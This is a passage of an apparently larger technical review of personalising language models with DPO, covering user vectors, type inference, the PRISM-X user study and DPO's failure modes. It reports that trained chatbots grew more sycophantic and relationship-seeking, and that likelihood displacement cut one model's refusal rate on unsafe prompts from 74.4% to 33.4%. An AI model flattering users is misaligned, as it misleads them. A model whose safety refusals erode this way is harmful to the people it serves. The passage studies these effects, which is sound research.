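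## One policy for each person, and whether people prefer it

Someone who writes a paragraph about a wealth tax and answers a few questions gives a developer perhaps a dozen preference pairs. The developer must then decide which part of a model to train on them. Read literally, Blair and Larson's proposal would require a separate DPO-trained model for every member of a group. Researchers who personalise chatbots have mostly looked for something smaller than a full model to store for each person, partly to save money and partly because a dozen pairs are too few to determine billions of parameters.

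Their methods make a model write differently for different people, but in a large experiment with real users, most of the benefit came from training on everyone's preferences together. Those users were also judging a chatbot's answers, not whether it shared their opinions.

### Where to keep a person's preferences

The most direct option is to train a full copy of the model for each person. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so an assembly of 100 people would need 1.6 terabytes and 100 training runs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, reject this as impractical because it takes too much computation and most users supply only a handful of preference pairs. For a small group making an important decision, the storage and computation may be acceptable. The shortage of data is harder to fix, since each copy is trained without the other members' data.

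One response is to use training data that people produce without being asked. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the messages that people send after reading an answer. If a user complains that an answer was too long, the researchers compute how probable each token in that answer would have been had the model seen the complaint first, and train the model towards those probabilities. This needs no preference pairs, but the researchers tested personalisation only on simulated users.

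An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Everyone can share the frozen model, but each new person needs a training run and pairs to train on.

*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to learn more from each question put to a user. A separate model scores answers on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and the user's past choices show which trade-offs between these qualities they accept. The method then skips pairs of answers when those choices already indicate which one the user would prefer. In tests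 with AI judges in place of users, it achieved a win rate of 60.7% on one chatbot benchmark, a small gain over the 59.0% from ordinary online DPO with the same number of questions.

Developers can also put a person's preferences into words. In POPI, one model reads four to eight of a person's preference pairs and writes a short description of their tastes. The description goes into the prompt of a second model, which everyone shares. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write descriptions that lower the second model's DPO loss.

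Chen and colleagues tested this on explanations of scientific topics for readers with different levels of education. The descriptions averaged 52 tokens, compared with 3,175 for the pairs they replaced. Without extra training, the second model ranked 71.5% of new users' pairs correctly when its prompt included a description, and 56.1% when it included the raw pairs. Training the second model as well raised accuracy with descriptions to 80.1%. Results were much worse on forum discussions. When the system had only a person's preference pairs to work from, accuracy was 50.2% without training the second model and 52.5% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

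An advantage of describing a person in words is that they can read the description and correct it. A stated opinion is already such a description, so POPI would help most with people who have made choices but written little.

The lightest option involves no training. It changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, compare the activations for a model's first reply with those for a later reply, written after the user has asked for changes. They average the difference over many of the user's conversations and add the result to the model's activations whenever that user asks something new.

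The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users, with 60 conversations each. An AI judge compared the answers, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the scoring system used in chess. On new topics, the best setting raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 1364 to 1605, equivalent to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. However, using the right user's direction instead of another user's raised the rating by only 32 to 72 points, equivalent to a win rate of 55% to 60%. That check covered only five users, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from something the users' directions had in common.

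Wang and colleagues also note that a single direction can't easily represent preferences that depend on circumstances, such as the wealth-tax writer's. The method needs access to the model's internals, and a direction may stop working when the developer updates the model.

A learned user vector is a list of numbers that goes in front of the prompt, like a description of the user, but its values are learned in training, like an adapter's weights.

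| What the developer keeps | Size with an 8-billion-parameter model | Data behind it | What a new person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 16 gigabytes | That person's pairs | A training run |
| Adapter | Roughly 1% of a copy, or less | That person's pairs | A short training run |
| User vector | 10 to about 41,000 numbers | That person's pairs and everyone else's | A generic vector, until there are pairs to fit their own |
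| Text summary | 50 to 500 tokens | 4 to 8 pairs, or the person's own words | Nothing more |
| Direction in activations | About 4,000 numbers | 60 conversations | Enough conversations, but no training |

### Personalised DPO

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced personalised DPO (P-DPO), which trains user vectors and a shared model together. A language model first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers (4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1). P-DPO adds extra lists, usually ten, before the prompt. These lists don't correspond to actual words, and together they make up the user vector.

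In one version, each person's vector is a weighted mix of $K$ components that everybody shares:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} V_k$$

$V_k$ is the $k$-th component and $w_{u,k}$ is its weight for person $u$. With ten components, each new person adds only ten numbers. Everyone's pairs help shape the components, while a person's weights depend on their own pairs. If the components came to represent common positions on taxation, a few pairs might be enough to place the wealth-tax writer among them. But a view that no mix of the components can express would be lost. In the other version, a person's vector is a common vector plus a personal offset, which allows more individual variation but needs more numbers per person.

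The loss has two parts. For a pair in which person $u$ preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, let

$$\Delta_u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

This is the usual DPO margin, except that the trained policy has the person's vector in front of the prompt. The reference policy doesn't. Let $\Delta_0$ be the same margin with a generic vector in place of the person's. P-DPO minimises

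$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[ \alpha \log \sigma(\Delta_u) + (1-\alpha) \log \sigma(\Delta_0) \big]$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the personal part gets. Suppose α is 0.5 and someone makes an unusual choice, for which the margin is 2 with their own vector and −1 with the generic one. The two parts of the loss are then 0.13 and 1.31, and their weighted total is 0.72. This pair mostly pushes the generic vector to change, but other people's pairs push it the other way, so it settles near the majority's preferences while the person's own vector can stay where it is.

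The method uses a generic vector for new users, so a newcomer gets whatever most earlier users liked. That may be acceptable for a recipe, but on a wealth tax it would give the newcomer the majority's opinion. The method can also take a written profile alongside the vector, so a developer could at least supply the newcomer's stated opinion as text.

#### Tests with invented tastes

Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 6 billion parameters. They took about 2,300 comparisons from each of ten annotators and replaced the real choices with invented ones, so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The table gives the share of held-out pairs that each method's implicit reward ranked correctly.

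| Annotators | Pooled DPO | P-DPO with personal offsets |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 58.9% | 91.0% |
| The seven who prefer longer summaries | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| The three who prefer shorter summaries | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Annotators absent from training | 55.4% | 55.3% |

P-DPO clearly learned which annotators liked what, without any description of them. Its gain over pooled DPO on the ten known annotators looks larger than it should, because pooled DPO did badly even for a pooled method. Based on the pair counts in the test data, always choosing the longer summary would have scored about 69% on the known annotators and 64% on the new ones. The result for new annotators is expected, since the model had no information about which taste they had.

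Better training can't remove the error caused by pooling people's preferences, which is larger for people in the minority. Li and colleagues prove that a pooled model predicts the share of people who chose each text. If 70% of people always want the longer summary and the rest always want the shorter one, the model predicts 70% for everyone, which is off by 30 points for the majority and 70 for the minority.

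In the summary test, putting all the weight on the personal part of the loss (α = 1) raised accuracy on the known annotators to 93.5%, but accuracy on new ones then fluctuated wildly during training. Using two shared components instead of five lowered accuracy on the known annotators from 91.1% to 72.8%, even though the data contained only two tastes. A model of a group's opinions probably needs more components than the number of camps expected in the group.

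For the three annotators who liked short summaries, the trained model produced empty ones. The training data contained no empty summaries, but an empty text best fits a preference for the shorter of any two. Li and colleagues count this as a success, which it is mathematically, but a real person who likes brevity would find it useless. A policy trained on opinions could fail in the same way. If the wealth-tax writer's only pairs favoured a moderate tax over none, the policy might learn that more tax is always better. This is why it is important to include the pair in which the writer prefers A (the moderate tax) to B (the heaviest tax).

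A second test compared training with prompting. It used six invented users, each with one simple taste, such as for concise or unfriendly answers. GPT-4 labelled between 8,000 and 9,400 comparisons and also judged the results. P-DPO's answers beat those of a model with the user's exact taste in its prompt 70% of the time, ranging from 48% to 90% across users. Training can therefore work better than even an accurate description in the prompt, at least when there are thousands of consistent examples.

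The third test used real people's choices from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted an AI model to behave and then rated answers from several models. GPT-4o played each user and compared P-DPO with pooled DPO, both of which also had the user's profile in text. P-DPO won 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons, depending on the version. Ties counted as wins for both, which makes it easier to get above 50%. No real user judged the results until the follow-up study two years after PRISM.

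### Inferring hidden types of people

P-DPO needs to know which person made each choice and gives each of them a vector. Another approach assumes that people fall into a small number of types and trains one policy for each type. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do this with a method called EM-DPO, which discovers the types during training:

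1. Start with $K$ copies of the model, one for each type.
2. For every person, estimate the probability that they belong to each type, from how well that type's policy predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each policy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to that type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The probability in step 2 comes from Bayes' rule:

$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)}$$

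Here $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of people who belong to type $k$, and $P_k$ is the probability that type $k$'s policy gives to a choice that person $i$ made. Suppose two types are equally common and someone has made three choices. If the first type's policy gives each choice a probability of 0.8 and the second's gives each 0.4, the person has an 89% probability of belonging to the first type.

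This can fail badly when each person makes only one choice between two texts. Suppose half of a group assigns a reward of −2 to having no wealth tax, 0 to a moderate tax and 2 to the heaviest tax, while the other half assigns the opposite rewards. A second group is indifferent between the three options. On average, both groups split evenly on every pair of options, so these choices can't distinguish the polarised group from the indifferent one.

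| Options offered | Choices in the divided group | Choices in the indifferent group |
|---|---|---|
| No tax, heaviest tax | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Moderate tax, heaviest tax | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| No tax, moderate tax, heaviest tax | 44%, 12%, 44% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Asking more people to compare pairs would not distinguish the groups, however many were added, but asking each person to pick a favourite from three options would. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that such three-way choices identify the distribution of preferences in general, provided that the options vary enough and that rewards are weighted sums of the texts' features. Pairs can also work if each person judges many varied ones, but the number of pairs each person must judge grows with the number of features that might matter.

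A test of EM-DPO used three invented personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice from each simulated person. For the two opposite types, EM-DPO ranked 58% of pairs correctly after training on three-way choices, against 52% and 55% after training on pairs. Policies trained with the true types known reached 76% and 77%, so adding a third option closed only a small part of the gap.

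EM-DPO was 71% to 77% accurate on simulated answers to opinion polls from four countries, with 32 answers per person. Ordinary pooled DPO was 68% to 75% accurate, and did slightly better than EM-DPO for two of the countries. Sorting people into types therefore made little difference to accuracy on the data most like political opinion.

When a group's members have written down their opinions, the developer is in a better position than the proof assumes, because the developer knows who wrote what. The developer could still use types to borrow data from people with similar views, but the model might then also adopt those people's answers to questions the writer left open, such as whether the heaviest tax is better than none.

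### What 530 people preferred

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited the PRISM participants back about two years later to try models trained on their own earlier ratings. The 530 who returned came from 52 countries, counted by place of birth, although more than 40% were born in the UK or the United States. Each of them compared four models:

- The base model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which already had its developer's general preference training.
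- The pooled policy was the same model after ordinary DPO on all the PRISM ratings.
- The personalised policy was the same model after P-DPO on those ratings, with the participant's own vector.
- The prompted model had information about the participant in its prompt and no further training. Some participants got the 8-billion-parameter model and others one with 70 billion, and the prompt contained either their demographic details alone or those details plus a summary of their preferences by GPT-4o.

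Participants held four conversations with every model, without knowing which was which. They could choose any subject for one conversation, and the others were about their values, something controversial where they lived, and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote an opening message, saw all four replies and picked a favourite. They then chatted with the models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100, and stating how much they would pay per week for each.

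| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating compared with base | Weekly payment compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both trained policies clearly beat the base model, but the evidence that the personalised policy beat the pooled one is much weaker. The gap in first choices was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests), and by the end of the conversations there was no reliable difference in how often people ranked each policy first. People did rate the personalised policy about 1.5 points higher on the 0–100 scale. Pooled training accounts for three-quarters of the personalised policy's lead over the base model on that scale.

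Kirk and colleagues expected that training a model on people who want contradictory things might make it worse for each of them, but they found no sign of this. They suggest that people share many preferences about chatbots. They also note that a pooled policy can adapt to people indirectly, because different people ask different questions. If people who ask about religion tend to like a certain style of answer, pooled DPO can learn to use that style for religious questions.

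That second explanation wouldn't apply to a group deciding on a wealth tax. Every member would be answering the same question, so the prompt would contain no information about whose opinion a pooled policy should reflect. Individual training could therefore matter more for opinions than it did in this experiment, but nobody has shown that it does.

Too little data may also have limited the personalised policy. PRISM contains about 46 ratings per person, compared with 2,300 comparisons per annotator in the test with invented tastes. Someone stating an opinion would usually supply even fewer.

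#### Length and flattery

The trained policies' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 57%. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised policy kept a significant lead over the base model, while the pooled policy lost more of its lead. This is the best evidence in the study that the user vectors themselves made a difference.

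GPT-5.4 then scored the models' conversations for several traits on scales from 1 to 10. Taken together, the two trained policies scored 0.50 points higher than the other models for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. They also scored 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which includes acting as a friend and claiming shared experiences, and 0.46 points higher for giving specific answers. They were slightly less willing to take a clear position.

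Allowing for length, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point for specific answers, 2.2 higher for each extra point for sycophancy, and 1.1 higher for each extra point for relationship-seeking. Taking a clear position made no difference. So training on people's immediate reactions gave them more of what they liked in a short conversation, including habits that may serve them badly over months. The scores don't separate the personalised policy from the pooled one, so they can't show whether personalising makes sycophancy worse.

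#### Training or prompting

Training did much better than prompting, but the prompted models' short replies explain much of the difference. After the adjustment for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely than the base model to be a participant's first choice. Training also needs much less computation at run time, because a user vector takes up the space of 10 tokens, while the prompts used 175 tokens for demographic details and 581 with the summary.

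The content of the prompt also mattered. Models given only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment, averaged 52 out of 100, below the base model's average, which works out at about 59. Models that also had a summary of the person's preferences averaged 59, roughly the same as the base model. This second result is more relevant to a personal policy made from a stated opinion.

Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models and did not try to find the best prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. The results suggest that P-DPO is a good way to personalise a small model's conversation, but they don't show that Blair and Larson would have done better by training their policies instead of prompting them.

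### Simulated users as judges

Most of the evidence for personalisation methods comes from AI judges that play the part of users. PRISM-X lets researchers compare these judges with the people they imitate. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the participant's demographic details, description of their values and account of how an AI model should behave. In one version, the simulated user read the participant's real conversations with the four models and then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

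The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, with the difference divided by six. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and random rankings average 0. For the self-consistency baseline, the researchers turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave directly.

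| Compared with the participant's own ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | about 79% | 68.8% |
| Simulated user reading the real conversations | 0.22 | about 61% | 40.1% |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32.3% |

Random guessing would pick the favourite 25% of the time. Participants were far from perfectly consistent, but they agreed with themselves much more than the simulated users agreed with them. The baseline compares two answers from the same session, so it may overstate how consistent people would be from one week to the next.

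The simulated users were of little use for finding out what one person liked, but they could identify the models that people generally liked. Averaged over everyone, their scores for the four models correlated with the human scores at 0.98 or more. That is a rather easy test with only four models, and the simulated users who read the real conversations still ranked the pooled policy above the personalised one.

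Some of their errors were unrelated to the people they were imitating. Simulated users who held their own conversations picked the first model listed as best 45% of the time and the last only 7%, although the order was random. They also tended to choose safe subjects such as remote work and universal basic income. Real participants were more likely to bring up abortion, immigration or Israel and Palestine, the kinds of issue where a personal policy would have to represent disagreement.

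The results for P-DPO on PRISM, for POPI and for UPSHIFT all rest on AI judges playing the role of a user. With GPT-4o as the judge, P-DPO won more than 60% of its comparisons with pooled DPO on PRISM data, but the real participants barely distinguished the two methods. The set-ups differed, GPT-4o is an old model, and newer methods of simulating users may do better. Even so, the gap is a good reason to give such figures less weight.

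### Liking an answer and sharing an opinion

PRISM-X asked people which model they liked talking to. The wealth-tax writer might most enjoy a chatbot that sets out both sides of the question and asks what they think, but that wouldn't show how the chatbot ranks the moderate tax, the heaviest tax and no tax. A policy that ranked all three as the writer does might be dull to talk to, since it would mainly tell the writer what they already believe.

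The policies were trained on PRISM participants' choices between answers of about 50 words, and those choices reflect tone, detail and helpfulness as well as any political content. The follow-up did not compare a policy's scores for political statements with the participants' own agreement with those statements, a comparison that Blair and Larson's use of personal policies calls for.

If the personalised policy had picked up people's opinions, one might expect its advantage to be larger when they discussed their values or a controversial topic. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between topics in how much participants preferred the trained policies. An effect on controversial topics could have been too small to detect, but the results give no evidence of one.

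Flattery would be a particularly misleading sign that a model represents someone's opinions. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever its user has just typed, so it can appear to share their opinion without any prior information about it. A personal policy in a group decision has to judge statements while the person is away, so it has no message from them to agree with.

Some findings are more encouraging for the use of stated opinions. Participants found it more acceptable for an AI model to learn from their written instructions or ratings than from their chat history, demographic details or psychological traits. When they saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, though nearly half made at least a small edit. Views on AI behaviour may be more stable than views on a tax in the news.

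Participants also judged which first reply felt most personalised to them. These judgements ranked the four models in the same order as their preferences did, and in 79% of cases the reply they liked best was also the one that felt most personal. The pooled policy, which had no information about the user, therefore felt more personalised than the prompted model, which was given the participant's details. How personalised a model feels seems to depend largely on whether people like its answers, so a person's approval of their own policy would be weak evidence that it represents their views.

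## Errors that DPO training can introduce

DPO can produce a policy that misrepresents a person even when every preference pair in their training data is correct. Its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to the two texts in each pair. It does not directly constrain the probability of either text on its own, or of any text outside the data. Correct rankings therefore do not guarantee the second step of the argument for personal policies.

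### When the preferred text becomes less likely

DPO training can lower the loss while making the preferred text less likely. In the worked pair from the derivation, with β at 0.1, training moved the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts from −40 and −38 to −36 and −44, for a loss of 0.31. If it had moved them to −44 and −54 instead, the preferred text's log-probability would have fallen by 4 and the rejected text's by 16, giving a margin of 1.2 and a lower loss of 0.26. The preferred text would then be about 55 times less likely than under the reference policy, and texts outside the pair would have gained the probability that both texts lost.

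Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability lost by the preferred text goes to texts with the same meaning, and they call it catastrophic if it goes to texts with the opposite meaning. To study the simplest case, they used prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned three models to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

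| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

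The preferred answer lost probability in every run. Opposite answers gained when the two answers in the pair meant nearly the same thing.

A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, and the token's logit depends on how well that list matches the model's representation of the text so far. A DPO update on a pair shifts the representation in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may match a third token's list better than the preferred token's. The update can then raise the third token's logit more than the preferred token's.

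An invented example shows how this could hurt the wealth-tax writer. Let each word have two numbers, one for support for a wealth tax and one for severity. "Moderate" has (2, 0), "heavy" has (3, 1) and "no" has (−2, 0). Training on A over B (moderate over heavy) moves the representation along (−1, −1), and a small step has these effects:

| Word | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward (β = 1) |
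|---|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.55 |
| heavy | −1.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.05 |
| no | +0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, but the policy now gives the highest probability to having no wealth tax. Scoring by implicit reward doesn't correct this, because "no" also has the highest implicit reward. Adding the pair A over C helps, because a move along (1, −2) satisfies both pairs, raising "moderate" the most and lowering "no". Both pairs follow from the writer's opinion, so a developer should train on both.

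For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement before training. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's representations at each token of the preferred text, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected text. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A high score means that the model represents the texts similarly. The researchers trained three models on groups of 512 chatbot comparisons with different scores. The higher the scores in a group, the more probability the preferred texts lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained.

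The number of edits separating two texts did not predict displacement. This suggests that similar wording alone does not make the hard pairs recommended in the work on embeddings risky, since those pairs have similar wording but opposite stances. Two statements on the same side of an issue may be riskier. A developer can check either kind of pair by computing the score, which takes one pass over the data.

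Displacement also made a model much less safe in a more realistic test. The researchers had two chat models each answer unsafe prompts twice and marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. DPO then cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on its training prompts.

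Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented this. It also raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy, which adds a fine-tuning term to the loss to keep the preferred text probable. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tests that remedy alongside DPOP, which adds a penalty when training makes preferred texts less likely, and a new variant, N-DPO. All three preserved the models' general abilities about equally well, but the fine-tuning term and DPOP reduced accuracy at ranking pairs more than the other methods did. These two are therefore better suited to a policy that writes than to one that scores other people's drafts.

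### Policies too small to hold the true preferences

No real policy can represent every probability distribution, and one version of P-DPO is especially limited in representing individual views because it describes each user with a vector of only ten numbers. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a policy with too few parameters reverse a person's preferences, even with unlimited, correctly generated data.

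Picture every possible reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for each text. The implicit rewards that a particular network can express form a surface in that space. DPO chooses the point on the surface that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \hat p_{ij}\big)$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the data compare texts $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the true chance that the person prefers $i$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the chance implied by the policy. If the true reward lies on the surface, the sum can reach zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise DPO can't match every $p_{ij}$, and it gives the most weight to the comparisons that appear most often.

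Their example has three texts, which the wealth-tax statements can replace. The true rewards are 2 for A (moderate tax), 1 for B (heaviest tax) and 0 for C (no tax). The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. Raising θ shifts probability from A to B, and no value of θ makes both A and B more likely than C.

| Training | A | B | C | Average reward |
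|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of B and C, 5 of each other pair | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| AuxDPO, either dataset | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

In the third row, most of the data show that B is better than C. The policy can fit this preference only by raising θ, which makes A the least likely text even though it is the best. RLHF would not lower the average reward here if its learned reward were accurate, which is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that RLHF works better with weak policies. The same imbalance could arise if a labelling model paraphrased B and C many times, even if it had predicted their order correctly.

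Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which gives each training text an offset, δ, and adds $\delta_w - \delta_l$ to the margin between preferred and rejected text. A constraint allows only offsets that would not change the policy RLHF would choose. In the example, this forces A and B to have the same offset, so the gap of 1 between their rewards must come from θ alone. With β at 1, their implicit rewards are −θ and θ, which gives θ = −0.5. Adding an offset of 1.5 to both then gives totals of 2 for A and 1 for B, as required.

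The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on general chatbot comparisons and tested it on a set of hard exam questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They also report a clear advantage for AuxDPO when training very small adapters, though they used far more data than one person would supply.

AuxDPO may make no difference for a personal adapter. It has one offset per text, so a dozen pairs give 24 offsets, while its constraint adds one equation per trainable weight. With tens of thousands of weights, the equations can normally be satisfied only if every offset is zero, which makes AuxDPO the same as DPO. An adapter of that size can fit a dozen pairs anyway. AuxDPO is more promising for a ten-number user vector, because ten equations leave at least 14 of the 24 offsets free.

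### Why β stops restraining the policy

β is supposed to keep the trained policy close to the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that it fails to do so when every label for a pair agrees.

Let Δ be the amount by which training has increased the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected texts. The margin is βΔ, so the loss on the pair and its slope are

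$$\ell = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}\big), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The loss always falls as the gap Δ grows, so the best-fitting policy makes the gap infinite and gives the rejected text a probability of zero. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches this policy, but not the policy itself.

If the person chose the text only a fraction $p$ of the time, the loss would have a minimum at

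$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is 0.8, the best Δ is 13.9 for a β of 0.1 and 1.39 for a β of 1, so β works as intended. When $p$ is 1, the best Δ is infinite for both values of β. A small dataset can make $p$ appear to be 1 by chance. Someone who would choose a text 80% of the time looks certain after one answer, and has a 52% chance of giving three identical answers when asked three times.

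Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a small policy on three options, using one comparison per pair, with results that fit a single ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top-ranked option for every β they tried. RLHF is less prone to this in practice because its reward model usually gives finite rewards, which the KL penalty can balance. Yang and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which DPO's implicit rewards grew without limit and even preferred texts ended up with almost no probability.

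A stated opinion gives this kind of label, since each of the wealth-tax writer's two pairs has one answer and no sign of doubt. With enough training, B and C both become extremely improbable, and a group method that uses raw log-likelihoods would treat the writer as extremely opposed to both. The developer can stop training early, but then the stopping point determines how strong the writer's opinion appears to be.

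#### A fixed target for the gap

The proposed remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what training maximises. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, and log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a text's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the chance itself, which cannot exceed 1, and this leads to a loss with a finite target:

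$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left( \Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, IPO aims to increase the gap by 5. In the worked pair, the reference gap is −2, so IPO aims for a gap of 3, which makes the preferred text about 20 times as likely as the rejected one. DPO had already increased the gap by 10, so IPO would reduce it. Suppose two texts start out equally likely and a person always picks the same one. IPO gives that text 62% of the probability when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1, while DPO moves towards 100% in both cases.

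IPO does not fix the other problems. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that even a perfect IPO fit leaves the rejected text more likely than the chosen text if the reference policy favoured the rejected text by more than the target. For example, if the reference log-probabilities are −40 for the chosen text and −30 for the rejected text, and the target is 5, the rejected text would still be about 148 times as likely as the chosen text.

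The individual probabilities can also still drift. In the worked pair, log-probabilities of −60 and −63 fit the target as well as −38 and −41 do. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a policy can fit IPO's target perfectly while moving arbitrarily far from the reference on texts outside the pairs. Razin and colleagues also observed likelihood displacement with IPO. IPO still seems a better starting point than DPO for one person's pairs, because β at least controls the gap.

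### Judging texts unlike the training pairs

A personal policy has to score statements that other people or a drafting system wrote. Swamy and colleagues, and Razin and colleagues in their work on implicit rewards, found that DPO's implicit reward ranks new texts less accurately than an ordinary reward model does. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this gap depends on whether the new texts resemble the training data.

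An ordinary reward model and DPO's implicit reward were trained on the same comparisons, starting from language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the same dataset, they performed about equally well, with the ordinary reward model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across five settings, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

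One of their tests, which closely resembles the task of a personal policy, used the same kinds of prompt but answers from a different model. The implicit reward again did worse than the ordinary reward model. The gap also affected later training. After two more rounds of DPO on fresh pairs, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model's labels won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, while the policy trained on the implicit reward's labels won 11.1%.

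A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests whether reward models can follow diverse preferences instead of one general standard. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. The best ordinary reward model of similar size reached 70.0%, and an older one with 7 billion parameters reached 61.9%. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. Still, the DPO model's low score suggests that implicit rewards may be poor at telling one person's views from another's.

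Lin and colleagues mention the conjecture that DPO ranks texts less accurately because it must also learn to write good ones, which is harder than recognising them. The route-finding experiment by Razin and colleagues is evidence against this. They attribute the worse ranking to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording.

The DPO loss is a poor guide to these errors. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs two policies with DPO losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and shows that the one with the lower loss wins fewer comparisons. The example uses freshly generated texts and exact preference probabilities, so neither old data nor wrong labels can explain the result.

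### Preferences that no score can represent

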